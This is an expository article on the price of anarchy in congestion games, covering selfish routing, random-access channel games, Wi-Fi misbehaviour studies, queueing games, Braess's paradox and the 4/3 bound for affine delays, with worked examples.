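# The Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games and the Design of Tolls and Intervention Rules

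## Selfish use of a shared resource and the price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how much a group loses when each member uses a shared resource in the way that is best for that member alone. It is the group's total cost under such selfish use divided by the lowest total cost possible if somebody directed everyone's choices. Researchers in economics, computer science and traffic engineering have calculated it for roads, Internet links, radio channels and queues. All of these get slower or less reliable as more people use them, and people deciding whether to use them consider their own delay but not the delay they cause others. The subject is a branch of game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Game theorists call the participants players, but network researchers usually call them users. A user can be a driver,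 a radio, or a computer that sends packets, the small blocks into which computers divide data for sending.

Much of the work concerns how to reduce the loss. A road authority or network designer usually cannot give users orders, but it can often change what each choice costs them so that users acting in their own interest use the resource in the way that is best for the group.

### Pigou's two roads

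The standard example goes back to the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou. *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) presents a version in which two roads lead from one town to another. The long, wide road takes one hour however many drivers choose it. The short, narrow road slows down as it fills, taking x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. There are so many drivers that no single one changes x noticeably, and each wants only to arrive as soon as possible.

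The narrow road never takes more than an hour, and it takes less whenever anyone is on the wide one. So every driver takes the narrow road, x rises to 1, and the trip takes everyone an hour while the wide road stays empty.

Now suppose that somebody could assign drivers to roads. A fraction x spends x hours each and the remaining 1 − x spend one hour each, so the average trip takes

A(x) = x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1 hours.

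The slope of this curve, 2x − 1, is zero at x = 1/2, where the average is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 of an hour. Half the drivers take the narrow road and arrive in thirty minutes, half an hour sooner than before, while the other half take the wide road and still arrive in an hour. The price of anarchy in this example is the ratio of the original average to this one, 1 to 3/4, or 4/3.

The better split does not last without outside help, because each driver on the wide road could save half an hour by switching to the narrow one. Drivers switch until the narrow road also takes an hour.

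With 1,000 drivers, each car on the narrow road lengthens the trip there by a thousandth of an hour, or 3.6 seconds. When 750 cars are already on it, a driver who moves over from the wide road saves about fifteen minutes but delays each of the 750 others by 3.6 seconds, or 45 minutes in total. The driver considers only the fifteen minutes saved. Economists call the delay to the others an externality, a loss that one person's choice imposes on other people. With 500 cars on the narrow road, the driver's saving and the others' loss are both about half an hour, so this is the best split. In general, when a fraction x of the drivers use the narrow road, one more driver there spends x hours on the trip and adds x hours to the others' combined travel time. The trip therefore takes up 2x hours of drivers' time, and the driver takes only half of that into account.

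### The terms of the theory

A strategy is one of the choices open to a user, here a road. A pure strategy is a definite choice, while a mixed strategy is a random one, such as taking one road with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each user, from which no user gains by changing only their own. John Nash's *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* introduced the idea for any number of players and allowed mixed strategies. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody. All the drivers on the narrow road would welcome a plan that sent half of them elsewhere, but no driver gains by moving alone. The social optimum is the set of choices with the best total outcome for all users, whether or not they would make those choices on their own.

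In a congestion game, each user picks a set of resources, and the cost of each resource depends only on how many users pick it. A lorry and a motorcycle therefore slow a road equally, though some later models drop this restriction. On a road map, the resources are stretches of road and a strategy is a route, the set of stretches a user takes from home to work. Each resource e has a delay function d, and if n users pick e, each suffers a delay of d(n) there. A user's cost is the sum of these delays over the resources they pick, and the group's total cost is the sum of n · d(n) over all resources. Much of the theory concerns affine delay functions, which have the form ax + b with a and b not negative. Both of Pigou's roads have affine delays, with a = 0 and b = 1 for the wide road and a = 1 and b = 0 for the narrow one.

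The model has two versions that behave rather differently. In a continuous-flow (nonatomic) game, such as Pigou's example, there are so many small users that no single one affects the delay. In a finite (atomic) game, there are a finite number of users and each one affects the load.

The price of anarchy is the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the cost of the social optimum. The price of stability is the cost of the best equilibrium divided by the same optimum. In models that count benefits, such as packets delivered, researchers instead divide the optimal payoff by the equilibrium payoff. Either way, the ratio is never below 1, and 1 means no loss. A network that could deliver 30 packets a second but delivers 20 at its worst equilibrium has a price of anarchy of 1.5. If it delivers none, the price of anarchy is infinite.

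Pigou's roads with two drivers show that the worst and best equilibria can differ in cost. The narrow road takes half an hour for one driver and an hour for two, while the wide road always takes an hour. If both drivers take the narrow road, each needs an hour and neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium with a total of two hours. If they take different roads, the total is one and a half hours. This is the optimum and also an equilibrium, because the driver on the wide road would still need an hour after switching. The price of anarchy is therefore 4/3 and the price of stability is 1. All equilibria of a continuous-flow game have the same cost, so in the continuous version of this example the two prices are equal.

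Because the price of anarchy is a ratio, it depends on what else the cost includes. If an hour of ordinary driving is added to the start of both of Pigou's roads, the average trip takes 2 hours at equilibrium and 1.75 hours at the optimum. Drivers still waste fifteen minutes on average, but the ratio falls from 4/3 to 8/7. The ratio also depends on how the group's cost is measured. For roads, the usual measure is total or average delay. If only the longest trip counted, Pigou's original example would show no loss, because somebody travels for an hour under either arrangement.

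Researchers also define the price of anarchy for a class of games as the highest value that any game in the class can reach. Pigou's example proves that this value is at least 4/3 for affine delay functions. With steeper delay functions, the ratio on the same two roads can be arbitrarily high.

### From carts to the Internet

Pigou published the example in 1920, in the first edition of *The Economics of Welfare*. In a few sentences and without numbers, the passage describes carts on two routes and proposes a "rightly chosen measure of differential taxation" on the crowded one. Many economists treat it as the origin of the congestion charge, but *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013) shows that Pigou meant the roads to illustrate a different claim. Pigou believed that a competitive industry whose costs rise with its output always produces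 too much, even where no producer harms another. The roads fail to illustrate this because the carts on the crowded road do harm one another, which makes the example a case of externality.

The American economist Frank Knight replied four years later, in *Some Fallacies in the Interpretation of Social Cost* (Knight, 1924), that the tax was unnecessary if somebody owned the good road, because the owner would earn most by charging exactly the toll that holds traffic at the best level. The example above shows this. Suppose the toll is measured in hours, so that a toll of p is the sum a driver would pay to save p hours. Drivers take the narrow road until its travel time plus the toll equals the one hour the wide road takes, x + p = 1. The owner's revenue is x · p = x(1 − x), which is highest at x = 1/2, the optimum, with a toll worth half an hour. Every driver still gives up the equivalent of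 one hour in time and money, so the owner collects the value of all the time the toll saves, and maximising revenue also maximises the time saved. The drivers are no better off than they were on the free road unless some of the money is returned to them. The argument also depends on the wide road being free and never crowded, since that limits what the owner can charge.

Pigou dropped the roads from the second edition, and McDonald recounts that economists then ignored them for about thirty years. Transport economists returned to them in the 1950s, this time as a model of traffic. One of them, Alan Walters, suggested in 1954 that drivers should need a special licence for central London by day, and the city adopted the idea almost unchanged in 2003.

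Traffic engineers had meanwhile arrived at the same contrast independently. In 1952 Wardrop's *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* compared two rules for how traffic might spread over several routes between the same two points. Under one, "the journey times on all the routes actually used are equal", and no unused route would be quicker. Under the other, the average journey time is as short as possible. Wardrop thought the equal-times rule was more likely in practice, because drivers would keep changing routes until none could do better, and the minimum-average rule was more efficient. The equal-times rule describes the Nash equilibrium of a continuous-flow game, and traffic researchers still call it the Wardrop equilibrium. In a made-up example with three routes, Wardrop found that the efficient rule did only slightly better, but gave no general bound on the difference.

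In 1973 the economist Robert Rosenthal gave the general definition of a congestion game and proved that every finite one has an equilibrium in pure strategies. His proof uses a potential function, which falls whenever a user makes a change that benefits that user. The function adds up the delays d(1) + d(2) + … + d(n) for each resource with n users, then adds these sums over all resources. A user who leaves a resource removes the last term of its sum, which is the delay that user had there, and a user who joins a resource adds the delay they will now have. The total therefore changes by the same amount as the mover's own delay. There are finitely many ways to assign users to resources, so a series of improving moves must end, and when it does, no user can improve by moving alone.

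Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, asked how bad an equilibrium can get in general, a question neither Wardrop nor Rosenthal had raised. They had the Internet in mind, where users and service providers act for themselves and no authority runs the whole. They related the question to two others in computer science. An on-line algorithm must act on each request before it receives the next, and its result can be compared with what full knowledge of the requests would have allowed. An approximation algorithm has too little computing time to find the exact answer, and its result can be compared with that answer. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou wanted a ratio of the same kind for a system that has the information and the computing power but lacks coordination, and they called it the coordination ratio.

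Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou deliberately compared the optimum with the worst equilibrium. Earlier work had used the best equilibrium, which in their view allowed users some implicit coordination, whereas they wanted to measure the loss from having none. A bound on the worst equilibrium also holds for whichever equilibrium the users reach. It does assume that they reach one, and Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou granted that this is not trivial without coordination, but they defended the equilibrium as an indicator of how uncoordinated users behave. Papadimitriou introduced the name "price of anarchy" in 2001, and it soon displaced the older one. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) adopted it themselves in the journal version of *Worst-case Equilibria*.

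*The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation* (Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) argues for measuring the loss at the best equilibrium, called the price of stability. In most networks, users work through a protocol, a shared set of technical rules that in effect proposes a solution each user can accept or abandon. A designer who writes the protocol can propose the best equilibrium, so the price of stability is the relevant measure. It can be far lower than the price of anarchy, which measures the loss at the worst equilibrium. In one of the paper's examples, k users need a connection and can share either a link that costs 1 or a link that costs k, with the users of a link splitting its cost equally. If all of them share the expensive link, each pays 1, and a user who switched alone to the cheap link would also pay 1. No one has a reason to switch, so the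 group pays k times what it needs to, although everyone sharing the cheap link is also an equilibrium.

Even the best equilibrium can cost more than the optimum. Suppose three users can either split the cost of a shared path equally or take private paths that cost 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The shared path costs slightly more than 1, so the total cost is lowest if all three share it. But each would then pay slightly more than 1/3, so the user with the cheapest private path leaves. The other two would each pay slightly more than 1/2, so the user whose private path costs 1/2 leaves too. The last user would have to pay the full cost of the shared path, and also leaves. The only equilibrium therefore costs 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83 times the optimum. With k users, the same construction gives a ratio of about 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k. Anshelevich and colleagues proved that the ratio for the best equilibrium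 is never higher than this sum in games where users split the cost of links equally.

### Two ways to close the gap

A designer who finds the loss too large can charge for use. A marginal-cost toll charges each user for the extra delay they cause others. On Pigou's narrow road, the toll is half an hour, which is the half of a trip's true cost that drivers otherwise ignore. The designer can instead use an intervention rule, which involves no money. This is a published rule under which a device in the network reduces users' service according to how much they use, for instance by dropping some of the packets of anyone who sends too many. Users pay a toll even when everybody behaves well, whereas a well-made intervention rule may never have to act, because the prospect of worse service is enough to keep users from overusing the resource. Both methods depend on what the designer knows about the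 delay functions and the users' preferences, and on how accurately the designer can measure what each user does.

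## Why users overload a shared channel or queue

Selfish drivers on Pigou's roads all arrive, but later than they need to. Selfish users of a radio channel can do much worse, because two packets that overlap usually destroy each other, and users who send too often may deliver nothing. Game theorists who study this mostly start from ALOHA, a sharing rule from 1970. Users send when they like, and whoever loses a packet in a collision sends it again after a random wait. The slotted version, from 1972, divides time into slots that each fit one packet, and users start sending only at the beginning of a slot. The rule is useful wherever devices must make contact before anyone has reserved time for them. MacKenzie and Wicker, in *Stability of Multipacket Slotted Aloha with Selfish Users and Perfect Information*, noted that almost all cellular systems of their day used it for phones' requests for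 access.

### The collision game

Park and van der Schaar (2008), in *Stackelberg Contention Games in Multiuser Networks*, state the problem in its barest form. A fixed group of users shares one channel, and each always has a packet waiting. User i chooses a transmission probability p_i once and sends with that probability in every slot. Sending costs nothing. A packet gets through only if nobody else sends in the same slot, so user i's throughput, the average number of packets delivered per slot, is

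T_i = p_i × (the product of 1 − p_j over all the other users j).

If two users each send half the time, each delivers a packet in a quarter of the slots. Another quarter of the slots are idle, and the packets collide in the remaining quarter.

The product in this formula is the chance that the channel is free for user i, and user i cannot change it. If that chance is above zero, user i's throughput rises in proportion to p_i, so user i does best by sending in every slot. If the chance is zero, because another user already sends in every slot, user i gets no throughput whatever p_i is, and all choices are equally good.

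So a set of choices is a Nash equilibrium exactly when at least one user always sends. If one user always sends, the others get nothing whatever any one of them does, and always sending is a best reply to any choices the others make, so nobody gains by switching. If nobody always sends, every user has some chance of finding the channel free and would gain by raising p_i to 1, so this is not an equilibrium.

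By the same reasoning, always sending is a weakly dominant strategy, meaning that it never does worse than any other choice and sometimes does better. Park and van der Schaar therefore expect every user to adopt it. Every slot then contains a collision, nobody delivers anything, and the price of anarchy is infinite.

In some equilibria, one user always sends and the rest hold back, but the rest have no reason to hold back. If four users each send a quarter of the time, each delivers about 0.11 packets per slot. If one starts sending in every slot, that user's throughput quadruples to 0.42 and the other three users' throughput drops to zero. Those three then lose nothing by sending in every slot as well, and if even one of them does, the first user's throughput also drops to zero.

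### The optimal transmission policy

How users should behave instead depends on how their results are added up. *Pricing and Intervention in Slotted-Aloha* (Canzian, Xiao and colleagues, 2012) gives user i the utility θ_i ln T_i, where T_i is the user's throughput and the weight θ_i is larger for users who value throughput more. The logarithm makes doubling a user's throughput worth the same whether the user had much or little, which favours users who have little. The social optimum is the set of transmission probabilities that maximises the sum of these utilities.

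The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the probability p_k enters the total in two places. It appears in user k's own utility as θ_k ln p_k, and in the utility of every other user j as θ_j ln(1 − p_k). If Θ is the sum of all the weights, the part of the total that depends on p_k is

θ_k ln p_k + (Θ − θ_k) ln(1 − p_k).

The first term is user k's own benefit and the second is the externality. A selfish user takes only the first into account, and it keeps rising until p_k = 1. With both terms the slope is θ_k/p_k − (Θ − θ_k)/(1 − p_k), which is zero at

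p_k = θ_k / Θ.

Both terms are strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. The optimal policy is for each user to transmit in a share of the slots equal to their share of the total weight.

Four equal users should each send a quarter of the time. Each then delivers 1/4 × (3/4)³ ≈ 0.105 packets per slot, and together they deliver about 0.42. With n equal users the total is (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is 0.5 for two users and 0.39 for ten. As the group grows, the total approaches 1/e, or about 0.37. In a large group that follows this policy, about 37 percent of slots carry a packet successfully, another 37 percent are idle, and the remaining 26 percent contain collisions.

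Users' throughputs can differ by more than their weights do. If one user has weight 3 and three others each have weight 1, the first should send half the time and the others a sixth of the time each. The first user then delivers 0.29 packets per slot and each of the others 0.058, a ratio of five to one.

A user following the policy needs to know the sum of the weights, or just the number of users if the weights are equal. Canzian and colleagues suggest that an access point could collect the weights and broadcast the sum. But knowing the sum gives a selfish user no reason to comply.

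The size of the loss also depends on the objective. If the objective is total throughput, the best outcome is one packet per slot, achieved when one user always sends and the others never do. This outcome is an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1 even though the price of anarchy is infinite, but it is as unfair as possible. With the logarithmic utilities, every equilibrium is infinitely bad, because at most one user delivers anything and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Total throughput also does not show how evenly the channel is shared. If one of four users always sends while the other three each send in a quarter of the slots, the total is 0.42, the same as under the optimal policy, but one user gets all of it.

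Some of the shortfall comes from a lack of coordination, not selfishness. Park and van der Schaar point out that two users who took turns would each deliver half a packet per slot, whereas two who send at random with probability one half each deliver only a quarter. The model rules out taking turns because each user must use one sending probability for all slots. The optimal transmission policy is therefore the best that uncoordinated users can do, and a scheduler could do better.

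### When each attempt has a cost

Users will keep sending when nobody can get through only if they lose nothing by trying. Sending drains a real radio's battery, and a small loss per attempt is enough to change the equilibrium.

*CSMA Local Area Networking under Dynamic Altruism* (Antoniadis, Fdida and colleagues, 2012) describes the case of two users and a single slot. A delivered packet is worth 1, and each attempt reduces the sender's payoff by ξ, a number between 0 and 1. If both users send, each gets −ξ. If only one sends, that user gets 1 − ξ and the other gets 0. This is the game of chicken, in which each player wants to go ahead only if the other gives way. It has three equilibria. In two of them, one user sends and the other stays silent. In the third, each user sends with probability q. A user will randomise only if sending has the same expected payoff as staying silent, which is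 0. Sending succeeds with probability 1 − q, so 1 − q − ξ = 0 and q = 1 − ξ.

At a cost of 0.2, both users send 80 percent of the time and a packet gets through in 32 percent of slots. At a cost of 0.5, they send half the time and a packet gets through in 50 percent of slots, the most two users can achieve by sending at random with equal probabilities. Higher costs reduce collisions but leave the users no better off, because each user's expected net benefit in the randomised equilibrium is zero whatever the cost, just as drivers in Pigou's example gain nothing by taking the narrow road.

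MacKenzie and Wicker modeled a channel with many users, who join when they have a packet to deliver and leave once they have delivered it. Users know how many others are waiting, and each attempt lowers a user's utility by a fraction c of the value of a delivered packet. When a great many users are waiting, each sends rarely, and the number of attempts per slot averages γ. The chance that a slot is free of other packets is then e^(−γ). If that chance is greater than c, a user gains by sending more often, and if it is smaller, by sending less often. At equilibrium the chance equals c, so γ = −ln c. The users deliver γ × e^(−γ) packets per slot, which equals −c ln c. If new packets arrive at this rate or faster, the number waiting may grow without limit.

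If the cost c of an attempt is a hundredth of the value of a delivery, users make 4.6 attempts per slot and deliver only 0.046 packets. At a tenth, they deliver 0.23. Deliveries peak at c = 1/e, where users make one attempt per slot on average and deliver 0.37 packets, as many as obedient users would. Higher costs leave the channel underused. At c = 0.9, users attempt so seldom that they deliver only 0.095 packets per slot.

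Altman, El Azouzi and Jiménez (2004) found in *Slotted Aloha as a game with partial information* that even when users do not know how many others are waiting, a suitable cost for retransmissions makes the equilibrium throughput equal to the best that a cooperating team could reach. *A Game-Theoretic Perspective for Efficient Modern Random Access* (2024) extends the approach to newer systems for large numbers of small connected devices, in which a device sends several copies of each packet and the receiver can recover packets from some collisions. The designer sets the reward for each success relative to the cost of sending, and the devices choose at random how many copies to send.

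The cost of a transmission depends on the battery, the transmitter and how much the user values the packet. MacKenzie and Wicker, and later Hsu and Su (2010) in *Random Access Game in Fading Channels with Capture*, say that a designer cannot easily control it. If the natural cost is near 1/e of the value of a packet, the channel works well without an added charge or penalty. If it is far below that, which seems more likely for a device plugged into the wall, someone has to add one.

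Antoniadis and colleagues examined whether altruism could replace a charge. In their model, a user who also cares about the others' throughput sends less often. A little altruism can therefore help when the channel is congested, but when it is not, it leaves slots empty and lowers everyone's throughput.

Better receivers also prevent a full collapse. MacKenzie and Wicker considered a receiver that can pick out the strongest of several overlapping packets if the nearest sender is sufficiently closer than the next nearest. If the next nearest must be at least twice as far away, and the senders are spread evenly over a disc, this happens in a quarter of collisions. Users who always send then deliver 0.25 packets per slot, compared with about 0.45 at the optimum, so the price of anarchy is about 1.8 instead of infinite. Hsu and Su studied users who each want to reach a certain throughput with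 as little energy as possible. They showed that, with such receivers, all users in some cases do worse if each can measure the current quality of its own connection and send only when it is good. This does not happen in the simple model, in which every collision destroys all the packets.

### What a Wi-Fi station gains by not waiting

Wi-Fi improves on ALOHA by having each station listen before it sends. When the channel falls silent, the station waits a short fixed time and then a random number of slots, drawn from a range called the contention window. It doubles the window after a collision and resets it after a success. The standard sets the smallest and largest windows, but each station applies the rules itself, and its owner can change them. With some open-source drivers this takes a single command.

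Patras, Feghhi and colleagues (2013), in *Policing 802.11 MAC Misbehaviour*, measured how much throughput a station can gain by breaking the standard. In their main test, on a network of small computers, three stations sent 1,000-byte packets to an access point as fast as they could. They repeated each three-minute run ten times. Two stations followed the standard, with a smallest window of 32 slots, and the third used 16. The third station got nearly twice the throughput of each of the others, which did worse than when all three followed the standard.

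Patras and colleagues also tested other ways of cheating. A station that held the channel for 6.4 milliseconds at a time, sending several packets in a row, gained a great deal. One that only shortened the fixed wait gained less, because it still sometimes drew a long random wait. As honest stations were added, up to seven, the cheater's throughput fell but stayed well above theirs. The researchers ran these tests to try out a remedy in which the access point withholds acknowledgements from stations that send too often.

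An earlier experiment, reported in *DOMINO* by Raya, Aad and colleagues, shows why the honest stations lose so much. Two stations uploaded data to one access point. One followed the standard, starting with a window of 15 and widening it up to 1,023 after collisions. The other kept its window fixed at 15, then 7, 3, 1 and 0. With each reduction, the cheater's throughput went up and the honest station's went down. The cheater causes more collisions, and the honest station waits longer after each one, as the standard requires to relieve congestion, which leaves more of the channel to the cheater.

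These measurements confirm that, as in the ALOHA model, a user gains by sending more than the agreed share while the others lose. They are weaker evidence for the collapse, because each of the two tests had only one cheater. For several cheaters, Raya and colleagues relied on a theoretical result in which, as in ALOHA, either nobody can use the network or one cheater dominates it. *Selfishness, not always a nightmare*, however, models selfish Wi-Fi stations within range of one another as players in a game with many equilibria and shows that one of these gives the best result both for each station and for the group. Where packets have to pass through several stations, the equilibrium falls only slightly short of the best result.

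Raya and colleagues note that a station has little reason to shorten its wait when few others want to send, and they cite an older study in which a single user accounted for the peak traffic 80 percent of the time. Most Wi-Fi traffic at the time also went from the access point to the stations, where the receiving station's waiting time matters little. A cheater can still interfere with that traffic by jamming packets meant for another station and forging the acknowledgements. In the researchers' simulations, jamming 30 percent of a station's packets was enough to stop its downloads. Jamming takes more skill than changing a window, and the cheater harms others deliberately rather than just ignoring the harm.

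### A queue with one server

In a queue, unlike on the free ALOHA channel, users who send more also delay their own packets, because packets that reach a busy router wait their turn. Users therefore stop increasing their rates before the queue collapses, but only after passing the level that would be best for the group.

The standard model is the M/M/1 queue. Packets arrive at random, one server handles them in order of arrival, and the time each takes is also random. If the server can handle μ packets per second and packets arrive at a total rate of Λ per second, the average delay is 1/(μ − Λ) seconds. For a server that can handle 1,000 packets per second, the average delay is 2 milliseconds at half load and 10 milliseconds at 90 percent load.

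Gai, Liu and Krishnamachari (2011), in *A Packet Dropping Mechanism for Efficient Operation of M/M/1 Queues*, analyse a game in which m users each choose a sending rate λ_i. Each wants high throughput and low delay, and the utility combines them in a ratio that network engineers call power:

U_i = throughput^α / delay = λ_i^α × (μ − Λ).

The exponent α is above 1 for users who care more about throughput and below 1 for those who care more about delay. Suppose that all have the same α. User i's best rate is where the slope of U_i with respect to λ_i is zero:

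α λ_i^(α−1) (μ − Λ) − λ_i^α = 0, which gives λ_i = α (μ − Λ).

Each user thus wants to send at α times whatever capacity is left over. Adding this up over all m users gives Λ = mα(μ − Λ), and solving for the spare capacity gives μ − Λ = μ/(αm + 1). So at equilibrium

λ_i = αμ / (αm + 1).

This is the only equilibrium. Earlier researchers also proved that users reach this equilibrium if they keep adjusting their rates to what is currently best for them, so it is a fair prediction of what selfish users would do in this game.

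With α = 1 and ten users, each user sends at μ/11 in equilibrium, so the server runs at 10/11 of its capacity. The sum of the utilities, Λ(μ − Λ), is largest at the lower load Λ = μ/2, where it equals μ²/4. In equilibrium it is 10μ²/121. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the maximum to the equilibrium value, 121/40, or about 3.

On the server with a capacity of 1,000 packets per second, the ten users would each send 50 packets per second at the optimum and wait 2 milliseconds. At the equilibrium, they each send 91 packets per second and wait 11 milliseconds, which is 1.8 times the throughput and 5.5 times the delay.

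The optimum does not last because each user can gain by sending more. A user who raises their rate from 50 to 55 packets per second gets 10 percent more throughput. The spare capacity falls from 500 to 495, which lengthens the delay by only about 1 percent. That user is better off, but the delay grows for all ten users, and their combined loss cancels the gain.

For α = 1, the price of anarchy with m users is (m + 1)²/(4m). It is 1 for a single user, who bears all the congestion they cause, 9/8 for two users, and about 25 for a hundred. It grows roughly in proportion to the number of users, and Gai and colleagues found that it grows at least this fast for other values of α.

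Here too the price of anarchy depends on which optimum is used. When α is greater than 1, the sum of utilities is largest if one user has the queue alone and the others send nothing. For ten users with α = 2, the price of anarchy is about 34 against that optimum and 3.4 against the best outcome that treats users equally. Gai and colleagues also compare the equilibrium with the optimum by the product of the users' utilities, which corresponds to the sum of their logarithms and favours equal treatment. By that measure, the loss for ten users with α = 1 is a factor of about 64,000, because the measure multiplies together ten individual losses of only about a factor of three each.

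## Route choice by a large crowd of small users

Drivers on their way to work and packets on their way to a server usually have a fixed journey to make and can choose only the route, whereas users of a queue decide how much to send. Pigou's two roads are the smallest example of route choice. When the users are many and small, selfish choices do no more damage in the worst case on a large network than on two parallel roads, even though routes on a large network overlap and a driver who changes route can delay people going somewhere else. The worst case depends on how steeply delays rise with traffic.

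### Equal delays on every used route

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, study a network of one-way links and a list of journeys, each with an origin, a destination and a fixed amount of traffic. Each link e has a delay function d_e that never falls as traffic rises. A flow is a division of each journey's traffic among its routes. If a flow puts traffic x_e on link e, the total cost is

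C(x) = the sum over all links of x_e · d_e(x_e).

A flow is an equilibrium exactly when, for each journey, no route in use is slower than any other route for that journey. This is Wardrop's equal-times rule.

It is not obvious that such a flow exists, because every move changes the delays for others. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten proved in 1956 that it does if the delay functions are continuous. Their potential function is

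Φ(x) = the sum over all links of ∫ d_e(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = x_e,

the continuous counterpart of the sum that Rosenthal later used for finite games. If a small amount of traffic δ moves from one route to another, Φ changes by δ times the difference between the two routes' delays. When Φ is at its minimum, no such move can lower it, so no used route is slower than another route for the same journey. That makes the minimum an equilibrium, and a continuous function on the closed and bounded set of possible flows always has a minimum.

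Conversely, every equilibrium minimises Φ. Delays never fall as traffic increases, so Φ is convex, and a flow is a global minimum if no small shift of traffic lowers Φ. If there are two equilibria, Φ must be constant on the straight line between them, so every link's delay must also be constant along that line. All equilibria therefore have the same delays and the same total cost.

If a fraction x of the drivers on Pigou's roads take the narrow one, Φ = x²/2 + (1 − x), which falls until x = 1. The crowd behaves as if it were minimising the total cost, x² + (1 − x), with the congestion term x² halved.

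This gives a bound for affine delays. The integral of at + b from 0 to x is ax²/2 + bx, which is at least half of x(ax + b), so Φ ≤ C ≤ 2Φ. If x is the equilibrium and y the optimum, then C(x) ≤ 2Φ(x) ≤ 2Φ(y) ≤ 2C(y). On any network with affine delays, the total delay under selfish routing is therefore at most twice the optimum, though the best possible bound is lower.

### A shortcut that slows everyone

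In 1968 Dietrich Braess found a network in which adding a road makes every trip take longer. Drivers travel from a start to an end through either a northern or a southern town. The road from the start to the northern town takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, and the road from there to the end always takes one hour. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. Before the new road is added, the routes are symmetric, so half the drivers take each, and every trip takes 1/2 + 1 = 1.5 hours.

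Now somebody builds a road from the northern town to the southern one, so short and wide that it takes no time. The first driver to use it to combine the two congestible roads needs 1/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 1 hour and saves thirty minutes. If a fraction z of the drivers use the shortcut and the rest still split evenly, each congestible road carries (1 + z)/2 of the traffic. The shortcut route then takes 1 + z hours and the old routes take 1.5 + z/2. The shortcut stays quicker until z = 1, when everyone uses it and needs two hours. No driver can then save time by switching alone, because either of the old routes would also take two hours.

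When a fraction z of drivers uses the new road, the average trip takes 1.5 + z²/2 hours, so any use of the road makes the average trip longer. The optimum is still 1.5 hours, with the new road empty, but the price of anarchy has risen from 1 to 4/3, the same as on Pigou's roads.

Joel Cohen and Paul Horowitz built a mechanical version in 1991. A weight hangs from two springs, one below the other, with a short string joining them. Two longer strings hang slack, one running from the support to the top of the lower spring and the other from the bottom of the upper spring to the weight. Cutting the short string makes the weight rise, because the slack strings tighten and each spring then carries half the weight instead of all of it. The springs correspond to the congestible roads, the long strings to the one-hour roads, and the distance from support to weight to the travel time.

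### Why affine delays waste at most a quarter

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that when all delays are affine, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 for any network and any number of journeys. At most a quarter of the time that drivers spend at equilibrium is therefore avoidable. Roughgarden gives a short three-step proof taken from José Correa, Andreas Schulz and Nicolás Stier-Moses. Let x_e be the traffic on link e at equilibrium, and y_e the traffic on that link in any other flow that serves the same journeys.

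First, freeze every link's delay at its equilibrium value d_e(x_e). Every user is already on a quickest route at these delays, so sending people along the routes of y cannot save time:

the sum of x_e · d_e(x_e) ≤ the sum of y_e · d_e(x_e).

The left side is C(x). The right side is not quite C(y), because it charges the flow y for the delays that x causes.

Second, work out how large that difference can be on a single link with delay ax + b. It is

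y · d(x) − y · d(y) = a · y(x − y).

The product y(x − y) is largest when y = x/2, where it equals x²/4. The difference is therefore at most ax²/4, which is at most a quarter of the link's equilibrium cost, x(ax + b).

Third, add this up over all links. The right side of the first inequality is at most C(y) + C(x)/4, so

C(x) ≤ C(y) + C(x)/4, and hence C(x) ≤ (4/3) · C(y).

This holds for every flow y, including the optimum. Each step is an equality for Pigou's narrow road, because the road has b = 0 and carries all the traffic at equilibrium and half of it at the optimum.

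Roughgarden and Tardos had used a longer argument that shows where the three quarters come from. One more user on a link with delay ax + b raises the total cost there by 2ax + b, which is the user's own delay plus the externality. At half the load, this full cost is ax + b, the delay at the original load. So if every link carries half its equilibrium traffic, all used routes have equal full costs, and this halved flow is the best way to serve half the traffic. The halved flow costs at least C(x)/4. Each further user adds at least the full cost of a route at the halved flow, which equals the route's delay at equilibrium, so the second half of the traffic adds at least C(x)/2. Serving everybody therefore costs at least three quarters of C(x).

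The same reasoning shows that there is no loss if every delay is proportional to traffic, with b = 0 on all links. The full cost 2ax is then twice the delay on every link, so routes with equal delays also have equal full costs, and the equilibrium is optimal. The loss in Pigou's example depends on one road congesting and the other not.

The theorem also limits how much harm Braess's paradox can do. Any flow that is possible without the shortcut is also possible with it, so closing roads cannot reduce total travel time below the full network's optimum. With affine delays, closing roads therefore cannot shorten trips by more than a quarter. In the device with the springs, cutting strings can lift the weight by at most a quarter of its distance from the support.

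Choosing which roads to close is much harder than bounding the gain from closing them. Roughgarden proved that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor smaller than 4/3 of the best choice, even when everyone makes the same journey and delays are affine. Most computer scientists think P = NP is false. Leaving every road open already guarantees a result within a factor of 4/3.

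### Steeper delays

If the narrow road takes x^p hours instead of x, drivers still all take it, and still need an hour. With p = 10, however, moving a tenth of them to the wide road would cut the trip on the narrow one to 0.9^10 hours, or 21 minutes. The best split puts a fraction y = (p + 1)^(−1/p) on the narrow road, and the average trip is then

1 − p · (p + 1)^(−(p+1)/p) hours.

This tends to zero as p grows, so the price of anarchy has no upper limit when delays can be arbitrarily steep.

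Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, showed that roads like these are always the worst case. The proof above explains why. Only its second step used the affine form, and it looked at one link at a time. For any other kind of delay function, let β be the largest value that

y · (d(x) − d(y)) / (x · d(x))

can take for any function d of that kind and any loads x and y. For affine functions β is 1/4. The third step then gives a price of anarchy of at most 1/(1 − β) on every network.

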